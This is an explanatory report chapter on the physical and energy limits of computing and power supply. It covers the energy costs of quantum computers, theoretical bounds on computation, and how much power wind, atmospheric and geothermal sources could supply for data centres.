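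Erasure accounts for very little of the energy in practice. Santos, Nath and colleagues (2026) worked out an energy budget for qubits made of single electron spins in silicon, in *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation*. (Some of them work for Quobly, which develops such qubits.) The two states of a spin differ in energy by only about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, but to act on the spin, the control electronics have to put 0.1 volts on a wire with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, which takes 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is 30 billion times as much, and not far below the energy of a 16-bit FLOP on an H100.

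The wires use little energy compared with keeping the machine switched on. The refrigerator draws 5 to 10 kilowatts even when the qubits are idle. If the machine performs one gate every microsecond, 10 kilowatts is 0.01 joules per gate. By comparison, KAIROS, the most energy-efficient supercomputer in the rankings that Santos and colleagues used, needs 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per FLOP. In their example with 100 qubits, preparing, operating and reading the qubits takes about 0.0001 joules out of a total of 1.3 million. The refrigerator uses 88% of the total, and the control instruments use nearly all the rest.

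That example leaves out error correction, which any long computation needs. Today's qubits fail about once in every 100 to 1,000 two-qubit operations. The standard remedy spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly measures extra qubits to locate errors without disturbing the data. At the larger of the two sizes Santos and colleagues consider, each logical qubit needs 1,249 physical qubits. At that size, a machine with a million physical qubits can hold only about 300 logical qubits of working data, because the rest of the hardware prepares special states that some gates use up.

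Such a machine would produce about 33 billion bits of error data per second, which conventional processors must decode as it arrives. At the Landauer limit, erasing those bits at room temperature would take 10⁻¹⁰ watts. Santos and colleagues estimate that the whole machine would draw about 100 kilowatts, with decoding and control instruments using the most. Their estimate assumes that 500 qubits share each control line. Today's instruments use over 5 watts per qubit, or more than 5 megawatts for a million qubits.

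More error correction can also make a quantum computer less accurate, because the extra qubits release heat and the heat causes errors. *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (Auffèves, 2021) calls for a research programme on such trade-offs. Auffèves's group found that when the cooling budget is fixed, accuracy peaks at a certain number of physical qubits per logical qubit and falls if more are added. *Optimizing resource efficiencies for scalable full-stack quantum computers* (Fellous-Asiani, Chai and colleagues, 2022) identifies cases in which leaving the qubits a little warmer and correcting more errors takes less energy than cooling them further.

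### Does refrigeration make quantum computing futile?

Superconducting qubits, the type that Google and IBM use, work at about 0.015 K. The Carnot limit for refrigerators implies that moving one joule of heat from that temperature into a room at 300 K takes at least 300/0.015 − 1, or about 20,000, joules of energy.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, argue from this that quantum computing on Earth is "thermally futile". The factor of 20,000 is correct, and no refrigerator can do better, but it applies only to heat released at the coldest stage, and they give no figure for that heat. If each of a million qubits released a billionth of a watt, the total would be a milliwatt, and an ideal refrigerator would need 20 watts to remove it.

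Real refrigerators use far more power than ideal ones. Parker and Vermeer (2023) break down the power use of Sycamore, Google's 53-qubit machine of 2019, in *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Sycamore drew about 26 kilowatts, of which 10 went to the refrigerator's compressor, 10 to 13 to chilling water for the compressor and pumps, and 3 to electronics. A refrigerator of this type typically removes about 20 microwatts of heat at 20 millikelvin, for which an ideal one would need 0.3 watts. Much of the difference comes from losses in the compressor and from having to remove, at warmer stages, heat that leaks in along wires.

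This overhead hardly grows with the number of qubits, as long as they fit in one refrigerator. D-Wave's Advantage, a more specialised quantum machine, has over 5,000 qubits and draws about 25 kilowatts. Other types of qubit can work at higher temperatures, which lowers the factor of 20,000. It falls to between 3,000 and 200 for spin qubits, which need 0.1 to 1.5 K, and to 74 for trapped ions at 4 K.

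Cooling a quantum computer takes a lot of energy, but it is worthwhile if the algorithm saves enough steps. In practice, the refrigerator's limited capacity to remove heat at its coldest stages is a tighter constraint. A milliwatt at 15 millikelvin is far more than present refrigerators can remove.

### Energy per answer

Breaking RSA-2048, a common type of encryption key, requires factoring a 2,048-bit number. Cryptographers usually estimate that this takes about 2¹¹² operations on a conventional computer. If each operation took as little energy as a 16-bit FLOP on an H100, the total would be about 3.6 × 10²¹ joules, nearly six years of humanity's energy use. Shor's algorithm, which needs a quantum computer, takes so many fewer steps that the energy per gate hardly matters. Parker and Vermeer estimate that it would use 890 megawatt-hours (MWh), about a billionth of the conventional total.

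A quantum computer can use less energy than a conventional one even when it is slower. Santos and colleagues compared two versions of the Fourier transform, which finds the repeating patterns in data. For 2^*q* data points, the conventional version takes about *q* × 2^*q* operations, while the quantum version takes about *q*² gates on *q* qubits. By their estimate, which includes 1,024 repetitions, the quantum version uses less energy from about 45 qubits upwards but is faster only from about 57. Between those sizes, the quantum computer takes longer than the fastest supercomputer, El Capitan, but draws so little power that it uses less energy than KAIROS. Fellous-Asiani and colleagues found a similar range for factoring.

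The Fourier comparison favors the quantum computer, because the conventional program calculates every value of the transform, whereas each quantum run ends in a measurement that gives a single sample. The estimate also leaves out error correction and the energy needed to load the data. Santos and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the result indicative. *Unveiling Energetic Advantage in Superconducting Cat-Qubits Quantum Computation* (2026) makes the same comparison for another type of qubit and puts the crossover at 26 to 28 qubits. At that size, a quantum computer could save little energy, because the conventional calculation uses only about 0.1 joules on KAIROS.

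Measured comparisons of energy use are rare. The best known is for sampling the output of random quantum circuits, a task designed to suit quantum hardware. According to Parker and Vermeer, the Sycamore quantum processor used 0.42 kilowatt-hours (kWh) on one such problem, and the Summit supercomputer used 21,100 kWh, about 50,000 times as much. But conventional methods have improved since, as Auffèves had warned they would. A Chinese team reported in *Achieving Energetic Superiority Through System-Level Quantum Circuit Simulation* (2024) that its GPUs had done Sycamore's original task with 0.29 kWh, against 4.3 kWh for Sycamore.

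### What a full machine might use

Most estimates for a full, error-corrected machine concern factoring. Parker and Vermeer started from IBM's plan to put up to 4,158 qubits in one refrigerator and assumed that it would draw 26 kilowatts, as Sycamore does, or 6.25 watts per qubit. They multiplied this by the 20 million qubits and 7.1 hours that an earlier study had estimated for breaking one key. They call the result extremely rough because it ignores the savings from larger refrigerators and the extra processing for error correction.

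Fellous-Asiani and colleagues estimated 1 to 2 milliwatts per qubit from the physics of each component, using highly idealised parameters. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (Dallaire-Demers, 2026) applies both figures to the same 20-million-qubit machine. Auffèves likewise thinks optimisation could reduce the power for cooling to a few tens of kilowatts, at which point error decoding would account for most of the power used. Without optimisation, she says, the machine could need gigawatts.

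Newer designs need fewer qubits. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2026) uses a figure of 897,864 physical qubits for the same key and assumes 10,000 per refrigerator, so the computer would need 90 refrigerators. The third row of the table assumes Sycamore's 26 kilowatts for each refrigerator and a run of one week, the upper limit Craig Gidney of Google gave in 2025 for a design of this size.

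| Basis of the estimate | Physical qubits | Power per qubit | Total power | Energy per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vermeer | 20 million | 6.25 W | 125 MW | 890 MWh |
| Fellous-Asiani and colleagues | 20 million | 1 to 2 mW | 20 to 40 kW | about 0.2 MWh |
| 90 refrigerators at 26 kW | 0.9 million | 2.6 W | 2.3 MW | up to 390 MWh |

Using a twentieth of the qubits cuts energy use by much less than a factor of 20, because the smaller machine runs for longer. The estimates in the first two rows differ by a factor of several thousand, and it is hard to say which is more accurate until someone builds a large machine. Niu and Kilic (2026), in *Estimating The Energy Consumption of Quantum Computing from A Full System Aspect*, also find that the energy use of an error-corrected machine depends mainly on how many physical qubits it needs.

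The most recent estimate for chemistry is in dollars. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) assumes that an error-corrected quantum computer exists and costs $7,000 an hour. Conventional computing is cheaper for six of the seven molecular systems it considers. The closest case is FeMoco, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms in the enzyme that lets bacteria make ammonia from air. Electricity could cost anywhere from a trivial fraction of that hourly price to more than the full amount. A 100-kilowatt machine uses about $10 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kWh, while Parker and Vermeer's 125 megawatts would cost about $9,000 an hour at the price they assume.

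### Why quadratic speed-ups are often too small

Shor's algorithm gives an unusually large speed-up. For many other problems, including general search, the best known quantum method gives only a quadratic speed-up, which reduces *N* steps to about √*N*. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush and colleagues (2020) found that, even under assumptions that favoured the quantum computer, a quadratic speed-up would probably not let it finish sooner than a conventional one. Error correction makes each step so slow that the problem has to be enormous before the smaller number of steps compensates. Quartic speed-ups, which reduce *N* steps to the fourth root of *N*, looked much more promising.

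The same reasoning applies to energy. Santos and colleagues' error-correction cycle takes 15 microseconds, and a basic logical gate needs about 25 cycles, or 375 microseconds. If the 100-kilowatt machine matches that cycle time and performs one gate at a time, each gate uses 37.5 joules, nearly three trillion times as much as a FLOP on KAIROS. The table shows how large a problem must be before the two machines use equal energy, generously assuming that one quantum gate accomplishes as much as one FLOP.

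| Quantum steps for *N* conventional ones | *N* at equal energy | Quantum running time | Energy used by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*N* (quadratic) | 7 × 10²⁴ | 33 years | 28 million kWh |
| *N*^(1/3) (cubic) | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 10 minutes | 17 kWh |
| *N*^(1/4) (quartic) | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 seconds | 0.15 kWh |
| (log₂ *N*)² (exponential) | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1 second | 0.03 kWh |

When a quantum computer offers only a quadratic speedup, dividing the work among many machines saves time but uses more energy. With Grover's algorithm, the standard quantum search method, a hundred machines finish only ten times sooner than one, so they use ten times as much energy in total. Dallaire-Demers studied an extreme example, Bitcoin mining, with funding from BTQ Technologies. Miners compete to find a number that passes a test, and someone succeeds about every ten minutes. Each step of a quantum search would take around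 300,000 of the most resource-intensive type of gate, so a miner would have to run a vast number of machines in parallel to finish in time. At Bitcoin's difficulty in January 2025, those machines would need about 10²³ qubits and 10²⁵ watts, compared with the 15 gigawatts the existing network uses.

These findings depend on current technology and algorithms, not on a law of nature. Babbush and colleagues say that much better error correction could change their conclusion, and better algorithms also help. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a study of a financial calculation, agrees with them about quadratic speed-ups but gives a less pessimistic estimate because its circuits are more efficient.

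### Neural networks

Quantum hardware in 2026 is too small and too error-prone to train or run a large language model, and nobody has proved that a future machine would use less energy than GPUs to do so. Quantum algorithms could in theory speed up parts of the job. A 2009 algorithm by Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd solves certain large systems of linear equations in exponentially fewer steps. But the data must already be in quantum form, the equations must meet several conditions, and the user can read out only a summary of the answer. Some related speed-ups have since proved smaller than claimed. In 2018, for example, Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm for product recommendations that removed the exponential advantage of a well-known quantum one.

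The most relevant positive result for training is probably *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (2024), by Junyu Liu and colleagues. They argue that an error-corrected quantum computer could carry out the usual training procedure in a number of steps that grows only slowly with the size of the model. Their argument requires that most of the model's weights be zero and that the influence of the starting point fade quickly enough during training. It is unclear how many commercially useful models would meet these conditions.

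Loading the model is a serious obstacle. If each weight took only one gate to load, at 0.01 joules per gate without error correction, loading a model with 500 billion weights once would take 5 billion joules. Present chips use around 1.8 joules per token. The machine might also have to reload the weights for each run, because measurement destroys the superposition. A quantum memory could supply all the weights at once, but nobody has built one near that scale.

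A quadratic speed-up wouldn't be enough here even if loading took no energy. A model of this size needs about 10¹² operations per token. The speed-up would reduce these to a million gates, which would use 10,000 joules at 0.01 joules each, or 37.5 million joules with error correction. Quantum computers might still help AI indirectly, for example by producing accurate molecular data for training ordinary models.

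### How fast can any computer run?

Quantum mechanics also limits the speed of every computer, whether or not it uses qubits. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system with an average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy takes at least

$$t \ge \frac{h}{4E}$$

to change into a state that a measurement can tell apart from the first with certainty. Here *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so each joule in a machine allows up to 6 × 10³³ flips per second. A single electron at the 0.7 volts of a modern chip has about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and could flip 7 × 10¹⁴ times a second. That is over 200,000 times as fast as the clock of a 3-gigahertz processor.

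The *E* in the formula is energy that the machine contains, and it can use the same energy again for the next operation. The bound therefore limits operations per second but not FLOP per joule. Xu and Li (2025), in *Information Physics of Intelligence*, mix up the two when they derive the Landauer limit from a principle of this kind. They equate its constant, which is an energy multiplied by a time, with *kT* ln 2, which is just an energy. (Stephen Jordan argued in 2017 that the bound isn't a strict limit on computing speed either. He described theoretical machines that take steps ever faster without needing more energy, so a firm limit requires further assumptions, for instance about how densely a machine can store information.)

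Memory has a bound of its own, which Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. A sphere of radius *R* that contains a total energy *E*, including the energy *mc*² of its mass, can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where *ħ* is *h*/2π and *c* is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The combined memory of 44 million H100s, roughly the world's present stock of AI computing, is about 3 × 10¹⁹ bits.

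Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) combines these ideas to describe a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would contain 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd calculated its memory, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, from the entropy of radiation with the same energy and volume. Only a black hole would reach Bekenstein's higher figure for its size, and a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

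Nobody could build Lloyd's computer with known technology. Its contents would be at about 600 million kelvin, and if its surface radiated freely, it would shine almost as brightly as the Sun and use up its energy in less than a billionth of a second. Even if each FLOP counts as 10,000 elementary operations, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be about 10²⁴ times as fast as all the world's AI chips combined. Heat would stop an ordinary computer long before it approached the speed of Lloyd's. At that speed, a computer that erased one bit per operation at room temperature would release at least 1.6 × 10³⁰ watts, roughly 4,000 times the output of the Sun.

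## How much power could be drawn from the atmosphere?

Sunlight supplies roughly 1,000 TW of power to the wind, and turbines could probably turn about a quarter of that into electricity. That much electricity would be around twelve times the power humanity uses now, but generating it would take hundreds of millions of turbines and would slow the wind over the whole planet. Other sources of energy in the atmosphere, such as lightning and the air's heat, are either far smaller or mostly unusable.

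### The atmosphere as a heat engine

The tropics absorb more sunlight than higher latitudes, so they are warmer. Air carries some of this heat towards the poles and, like steam in an engine, does work that drives the wind. Friction eventually turns the wind's energy back into heat. Averaged over years, the atmosphere generates wind energy as fast as friction dissipates it. That rate is therefore the most power turbines could extract indefinitely, unless the turbines changed the rate.

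Kleidon (2020), in *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere and its use*, estimates the rate from a model with only two boxes, the tropics and everywhere else, each covering half the planet. The tropical box absorbs 306 watts of sunlight per square metre and the other 177. A surface radiates about 2.17 watts per square metre more for each kelvin of warming (a constant called *b* below), so if no heat moved between the boxes, the tropics would be 59 K warmer. If the air carries *J* watts away from each square metre of the tropics, the difference shrinks to

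$$T_h - T_c = \frac{(306 - 177) - 2J}{b}$$

The Carnot limit then gives the most power the winds can have, averaged over the whole planet:

$$G = \frac{J}{2} \cdot \frac{T_h - T_c}{T_h}$$

Carrying more heat gives the engine more energy to convert into motion, but it also reduces the temperature difference that drives it. At *J* = 64.5 watts per square metre, the difference disappears and the engine generates no power. Power is greatest at half that heat flow, about 32 watts per square metre, which leaves a difference of 30 K and generates motion at a rate of 1.6 watts per square metre. Over the whole Earth, that is about 800 TW.

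Estimates based on weather observations are higher, at 2.1 to 2.5 watts per square metre, or 1,100 to 1,300 TW, so the model must leave something out. Kleidon's candidates include tropical circulation and cyclones, which draw on the heat released when water vapour condenses, and local winds such as sea breezes. The 800 TW is therefore not a strict limit, but the model does explain why less than 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs becomes large-scale wind. Solar panels, which don't rely on a heat engine, convert over 20% of the light that reaches them.

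### Why turbines slow one another down

The wind brings ½*ρv*³ watts to each square metre of a turbine's rotor, where *ρ* is the density of the air and *v* its speed. The rotor can't take all of this, because air that stopped completely would block the air behind it. If the air leaves at a fraction *r* of its original speed, the share of its energy that the turbine captures is

$$\frac{1+r}{2}\,(1 - r^2)$$

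This fraction is greatest when *r* is one third, where it equals 16/27, or 59%. This maximum, called the Betz limit, follows from the conservation of mass and momentum, so no rotor design can exceed it. Modern turbines already reach 40 to 50% when they run below their rated power.

The Betz limit assumes that each turbine meets undisturbed wind, which isn't true inside a large wind farm. According to Kleidon, about 455 watts of wind energy typically pass through each vertical square metre of air just above the ocean, but only about 1.8 watts come down from higher air to replenish the wind over each square metre of sea. A small farm gets most of its energy from wind that blows in from the side. Deep inside a large one, upwind turbines have already taken much of that energy, and the rest has to come from above. Kleidon estimates that the two supplies are equal when a farm extends about 100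 km downwind.

He also derives a limit for very large farms. Suppose the momentum that comes down from above is fixed, and that surface friction and turbines compete for it. Surface friction rises with the square of the wind speed, so turbines that take a share *f* of the momentum reduce the speed to √(1 − *f*) times its natural value. The power they remove is proportional to force times speed:

$$f\sqrt{1-f}$$

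Turbines produce the most power when they take two thirds of the momentum, which cuts the wind speed by 42%. They then remove 38% of the energy that friction would have dissipated near the surface, but a third of this goes into turbulence behind the rotors, which leaves 26%. If 26% applies to all of the roughly 2 watts per square metre that the atmosphere generates, the limit is about 0.5 watts per square metre, or 260 TW for the whole planet. The limit would be lower for turbines close to the ground, because friction higher up would dissipate much of the energy before it reached them.

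### How far apart are the estimates?

Researchers have argued over the limits of wind power since the early 2010s. The two sides are often described as disagreeing widely, though their estimates for the planet as a whole are almost the same. Jacobson and Archer (2012), in *Saturation wind power potential and its implications for wind energy*, concluded that "no fundamental barrier" prevents getting several times the world's power from wind. Kleidon and Lee Miller have stressed how little power a large area can supply.

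Jacobson and Archer used a global climate model with 68 layers of air, 15 of them in the lowest kilometre. They represented each 5-megawatt turbine by its actual power curve and removed the energy from the five layers its rotor passed through. They also returned the electricity to the model as heat at the surface. With turbines over the entire planet, including the oceans, output levelled off at about 253 TW.

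Miller and Kleidon (2016), in *Wind speed reductions by large-scale wind turbine deployments lower turbine efficiencies*, used a simpler climate model that treated turbines as extra drag near the surface, and got 270 TW. A third team, led by Kate Marvel of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also added drag to a climate model and found that surface turbines could extract at least 400 TW. That figure is the energy the wind loses, only some of which becomes electricity. Miller and Kleidon estimated the electricity in Marvel's simulations at 282 TW. Adams and Keith (2013), in *Are global wind power resource estimates overstated?*, had already suggested that such losses could explain the gap with Jacobson and Archer's estimate.

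The estimates differ more for land alone. *Estimating maximum global land surface wind power extractability and associated climatic consequences* (Miller, Gans and Kleidon, 2011) gives 68 TW from an initial simple calculation but only 34 TW from a climate model.

| Estimate of electricity | Whole planet (TW) | Watts per m² | Land (TW) | Watts per m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and Archer | 253 | 0.50 | 72 | 0.54 |
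| Miller and Kleidon | 270 | 0.53 | 49 | 0.37 |
| Marvel's team | 282 | 0.55 | | |
| Miller, Gans and Kleidon | | | 34 | 0.26 |
| Jacobson and Archer, if turbines did not slow the wind | 1,750 | 3.43 | | |

The estimates for land probably differ partly because the models start with different wind speeds. Without turbines, winds over land averaged 7.5 metres per second in Jacobson and Archer's model, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 in the two Jena models.

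The main disagreement between estimates is in the last row. Many older estimates multiplied the output of an isolated turbine by the number that would fit on the land, which gave 3 to 6 watts per square metre over large areas. Every model that accounts for turbines slowing the wind gives about a tenth of that.

The teams also disagree about what happens if people keep adding turbines after output reaches its maximum. Jacobson and Archer describe a plateau, while Miller and Kleidon find that output falls. In Jacobson and Archer's own coarser simulations, doubling the number of turbines from 573 million to 1,146 million lowered output slightly, from 228 to 224 TW, although output on land was still rising slowly at the highest density. Either way, the last turbines would be a very poor investment. At Miller and Kleidon's maximum, each turbine produces about 20% of what it would produce alone.

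All of these land estimates exceed the 20 TW that humanity uses, but they assume turbines on practically all land outside Antarctica, including forests, mountains and cities. Economic constraints and competing uses of land would stop construction long before it reached the physical limits.

### Measurements from wind farms

No wind farm is large enough to test the global figures, but existing farms show the expected decline in power per square metre as farm size increases. In *Power production and area usage of offshore wind*, Nøst and Abou Houran (2025) analysed half-hourly production data from 31 North Sea farms, excluding periods when technical faults had reduced output. Farms smaller than 10 square kilometres can produce more than 6 watts per square metre, while those of about 1,000 square kilometres produce around 1.

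Nøst and Abou Houran then fitted a curve based on the energy available to a farm from the side and from the air above it. The fit implies that a very large farm would produce 0.78 ± 0.58 watts per square metre. The uncertainty is too wide to distinguish between the models, but if the form of the curve is right, the result rules out 3 watts per square metre over very large areas of the North Sea. They also cite measurements in the United States, where farms larger than about 100 square kilometres produced around 0.5 watts per square metre.

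Adams and Keith reached a similar figure with a regional weather model of the central United States. They simulated farms of 2,700, 30,000 and 270,000 square kilometres and found that output stayed at about 1 watt per square metre however densely they packed the turbines. They simulated only ten days in January 2006, when winds were good, so the yearly average could be lower.

At 1 watt per square metre, a data centre drawing a steady gigawatt would need 1,000 square kilometres of wind farm, plus storage or another source of power for calm days. All the data centres of 2025, at 55 GW, would need about 55,000 square kilometres, more than the area of Denmark. The turbines take up only a small part of the land, so people can still farm or graze animals between them. A large wind farm also leaves a wake of slower air that can reach neighbouring wind farms. Satellite images have shown wakes extending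 more than 70 km in the North Sea, and they may lead to disputes between operators and even countries.

### Effects on the climate

Turbines could slow the wind enough to change the weather well before reaching any limit on power. At maximum power in Miller and Kleidon's model, wind speeds fall by 44% over land and 50% over the oceans.

Slower wind evaporates less water, which left less water vapour in the air in Jacobson and Archer's simulations. Because water vapour is a greenhouse gas, the planet's surface air cooled slightly in 15 of the 16 simulations with surface turbines. Jacobson and Archer call the temperature results uncertain, because clouds are hard to model and each full simulation covered only five years, while the climate takes decades to adjust.

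Scientific American's *The Sky Is the Limit for Wind Power* opens by claiming that the world could extract roughly 100 times as much power as it now uses with minimal consequences for the climate. But Marvel's team found only that extracting about as much power as humanity uses, from turbines spread evenly over the Earth, was unlikely to affect the climate substantially. Extraction near the maximum had pronounced effects. The title of a 2020 paper, *20% of US electricity from wind will have limited impacts*, suggests that extracting much smaller amounts would also have limited effects on system efficiency and regional climate.

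### Winds at high altitude

Air at 10 km is only about a third as dense as air at sea level, but the wind there is much faster. A jet stream blowing at 30 metres per second delivers about 5,500 watts to each square metre of rotor, 12 times as much as the typical wind just above the ocean.

That figure measures how much energy passes by, not how quickly the atmosphere can replace it. There is very little friction high above the ground, so the wind can stay fast with hardly any new energy, but turbines would slow it down. Models disagree about how much power turbines could extract there. In 2011, Miller, Fabian Gans and Kleidon estimated that the jet streams could supply only 7.5 TW. Jacobson and Archer got 378 TW, about 50 times as much, and attributed the difference to the earlier model's use of only ten layers of air and of drag in place of a turbine power curve. Marvel's team estimated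 that high-altitude winds as a whole could supply about 1,800 TW.

The largest figure is the most doubtful, because it exceeds the 1,100 to 1,300 TW of kinetic energy that the whole atmosphere is thought to generate. It could be right only if the turbines made the atmosphere generate more. Kleidon argues that the atmosphere already generates about as much as it can, and that the motion in Marvel's simulations differed considerably from observations, even apart from the issue of high extraction rates. The model generated about 50% more kinetic energy than observed and contained only a quarter as much. Choosing between 7.5 and 378 TW is harder, since nobody has extracted power from a jet stream on any scale.

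Both models predict large side effects. In Jacobson and Archer's model, jet-stream turbines cooled the surface by more than 1 °C. In the Jena simulations, they changed how the upper air carried heat towards the poles, and the atmosphere generated about a third less motion.

The devices flown so far have stayed much lower. Some carry turbines and send electricity down a cable. Others are kites that turn a generator on the ground by pulling a tether off a drum. Reeling the tether back in uses a little of the energy. In 2019, Makani, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew a 26-metre wing rated at 600 kilowatts from a floating platform off Norway. Alphabet closed the company the following year. In January 2026, Chinese developers reported that the S2000, a helium-filled craft rated at up to 3 megawatts, had reached 2,000 metres and generated 385 kilowatt-hours in a test, less than eight minutes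 of output at full power. For comparison, a large offshore wind turbine is rated at about 15 megawatts.

Flying kites at a few hundred metres can still be worthwhile, because the wind is stronger and steadier there than near the ground. However, this air is usually within the layer that surface friction slows, so a large fleet of kites would face the same 26% limit as ordinary turbines.

### What better engineering could add

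Even perfect rotors designed by an AI would add little power. Raising an isolated turbine's efficiency from 40 or 50% to the Betz limit would multiply its output by 1.2 to 1.5. The gain would be even smaller across a very large farm, because the supply of energy from the air above limits the farm's total output.

Choosing better sites could help much more. Jacobson and Archer tested three ways of placing the same four million turbines. The turbines produced 1.6 TW when packed into the Great Plains, the Sahara and the Gobi, 3.9 TW when divided among eight windy regions, and 7.5 TW when spread over most land outside the tropics and polar regions. Possner and Caldeira (2017), in *Geophysical potential for wind energy over the open oceans*, found that parts of the open ocean, where the wind may be replenished unusually fast, may sustain considerably more than the 1.5 watts per square metre that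 others had proposed as a limit for large farms. Building and maintaining turbines there would be expensive, as would bringing the power ashore, though a floating data centre would avoid the need for a cable to land.

Software can also adjust turbines so that their wakes miss the turbines behind them, which typically raises output by a few percent but doesn't increase the wind the atmosphere generates. Forecasting makes wind power more useful without increasing the amount generated. In 2019, Google's AI company DeepMind said that predicting output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of Google's wind power by roughly 20%, because the operator could promise deliveries to the grid in advance. A data centre could use similar forecasts to schedule training runs for windy hours.

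### Lightning and humid air

Inventors have long hoped to draw power from storms, moisture and the air's warmth. Nobody seems to have seriously argued in print that an advanced AI would rely on any of these, or on the jet streams, and rough calculations suggest why.

Thunderstorms keep the upper atmosphere at about 250,000 volts relative to the ground, and a current of around 1,000 amperes leaks back down through fair-weather air worldwide. This loop is called the global electric circuit. Multiplying the voltage by the current gives 250 megawatts for the entire planet, about a quarter of what the Colossus 2 data centre draws.

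Lightning releases more power. Satellites record about 45 flashes a second, and a typical flash releases on the order of a billion joules, which gives an average of 45 GW, slightly less than data centres used in 2025. Most flashes never reach the ground, and those that do lose most of their energy heating the air along the way. A gigawatt data centre would need all the energy from one flash every second. Even in a region with ten ground strikes per square kilometre a year, that would mean capturing every strike over about 3 million square kilometres.

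Humid air can produce a steady current in the laboratory. In 2020, a team at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported that a film of protein nanowires 7 thousandths of a millimetre thick sustained about 0.5 volts, with a current of about 17 millionths of an ampere per square centimetre. Even if the film could deliver its full voltage and current at once, it would produce only 0.085 watts per square metre. An H100 GPU would need over 8,000 square metres of it. Stacking the films with air gaps between them would take up less land but require the same amount of material.

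Moisture also can't supply energy indefinitely unless some air is drier than the rest. Once a material has absorbed as much water as it can hold at a given humidity, the flow of moisture stops, and drying the material takes energy. A shoreline or lake surface offers a lasting difference in humidity because water keeps evaporating into drier air. At 50% humidity, each molecule that evaporates can do at most *kT* ln 2 of work, which is about 4% of the heat needed to evaporate it and happens to equal the Landauer limit.

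So much water evaporates that the total is still considerable, and far more than lightning could supply. A group at Columbia University led by Ozgur Sahin calculated in 2017 that lakes and reservoirs in the United States could in principle supply up to 325 GW. Collecting it would mean covering the water with engines. The group has built engines driven by bacterial spores that swell and shrink with humidity, but so far they can power little more than a small light or a toy car.

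### Why the warmth of the air is mostly useless

Cooling the whole atmosphere by 1 °C would release about 5 × 10²¹ joules of heat, enough to cover humanity's energy use for eight years. Turning this heat into electricity would also cool the surroundings, which seems ideal for a data centre.

The second law of thermodynamics rules out drawing power from the air's heat when everything is at the same temperature. An engine that took heat *Q* from air at temperature *T* would lower the air's entropy by *Q*/*T*. If it turned all of the heat into work, nothing else would gain entropy, so the total would fall. A real engine has to pass some of the heat to a colder place, where the same amount of heat adds more entropy than it removed from the air. The Carnot limit, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work, is therefore zero when the two temperatures are equal. With a cellar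 10 °C cooler than the air outside, an engine could convert at most about 3% of the heat, and only until the cellar warmed up.

A generator can use the night sky as a heat sink that never warms up. A surface facing a clear sky radiates heat into space and can become several degrees cooler than the air around it. In 2019, researchers in California used this temperature difference to generate about 0.025 watts per square metre, enough to light a small lamp. At that rate, a gigawatt would require 40,000 square kilometres of surface, though better devices could produce more.

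Even a highly intelligent machine could not gain net energy by sorting air molecules to create its own temperature difference. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell proposed a thought experiment in which a doorkeeper, later known as Maxwell's demon, watches individual molecules and opens a tiny door only for fast ones. A machine that did this would eventually have to erase its records, which takes at least as much energy as it gained by sorting the molecules. Checking a bit before erasing it saves no energy for the same reason.

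## How much power could be drawn from the Earth's heat?

Underground heat is more useful than heat in the air because rock a few kilometres down is much hotter than the surface, and an engine can exploit the difference. Only about 47 TW of heat flows out of the planet, but the heat stored in the top 8 km of rock could probably generate enough electricity to meet humanity's present energy use for centuries. This stored heat is replaced so slowly that a geothermal power station in effect mines it, and needs new rock once the old rock has cooled.

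### Flow and store

Roughly half of the Earth's heat flow comes from radioactive decay, and the rest is left over from the planet's formation. Davies and Davies (2010), in *Earth's surface heat flux*, estimate the total at 47 ± 2 TW, based on 38,347 measurements. Water circulating through young ocean crust carries away heat that the instruments miss, so Davies and Davies used a cooling model there. The continents, including their submerged edges, account for only 14.7 TW, an average of 0.071 watts per square metre.

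A power station that used only this flow and turned 12% of the heat into electricity would need all the heat flowing through about 118,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Pennsylvania, to produce a gigawatt. A wind farm with the same output needs about 1,000 square kilometres.

The top 8 km of the continents holds about 4 × 10²⁶ joules of heat above surface temperature. That equals more than 600,000 years of humanity's energy use, although much of this rock is too cool to be a good source of electricity. The temperature rises by an average of 25 °C per kilometre of depth in the upper continental crust, and by more than 50 °C in some volcanic areas, according to the IEA's *The Future of Geothermal Energy* (2024). At the average rate, the top 8 km of rock is on average 100 °C warmer than the surface, and each cubic metre releases about 2.4 million joules for every degree it cools. Heat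 flowing from below at 14.7 TW would take almost 900,000 years to replace the stored heat.

### Why a geothermal plant mines heat

A cubic kilometre of granite has a mass of about 2.7 × 10¹² kg, and each kilogram releases about 900 joules per kelvin of cooling. Cooling the whole block by 100 K therefore releases

$$2.7 \times 10^{12} \times 900 \times 100 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{17}\ \text{joules}$$

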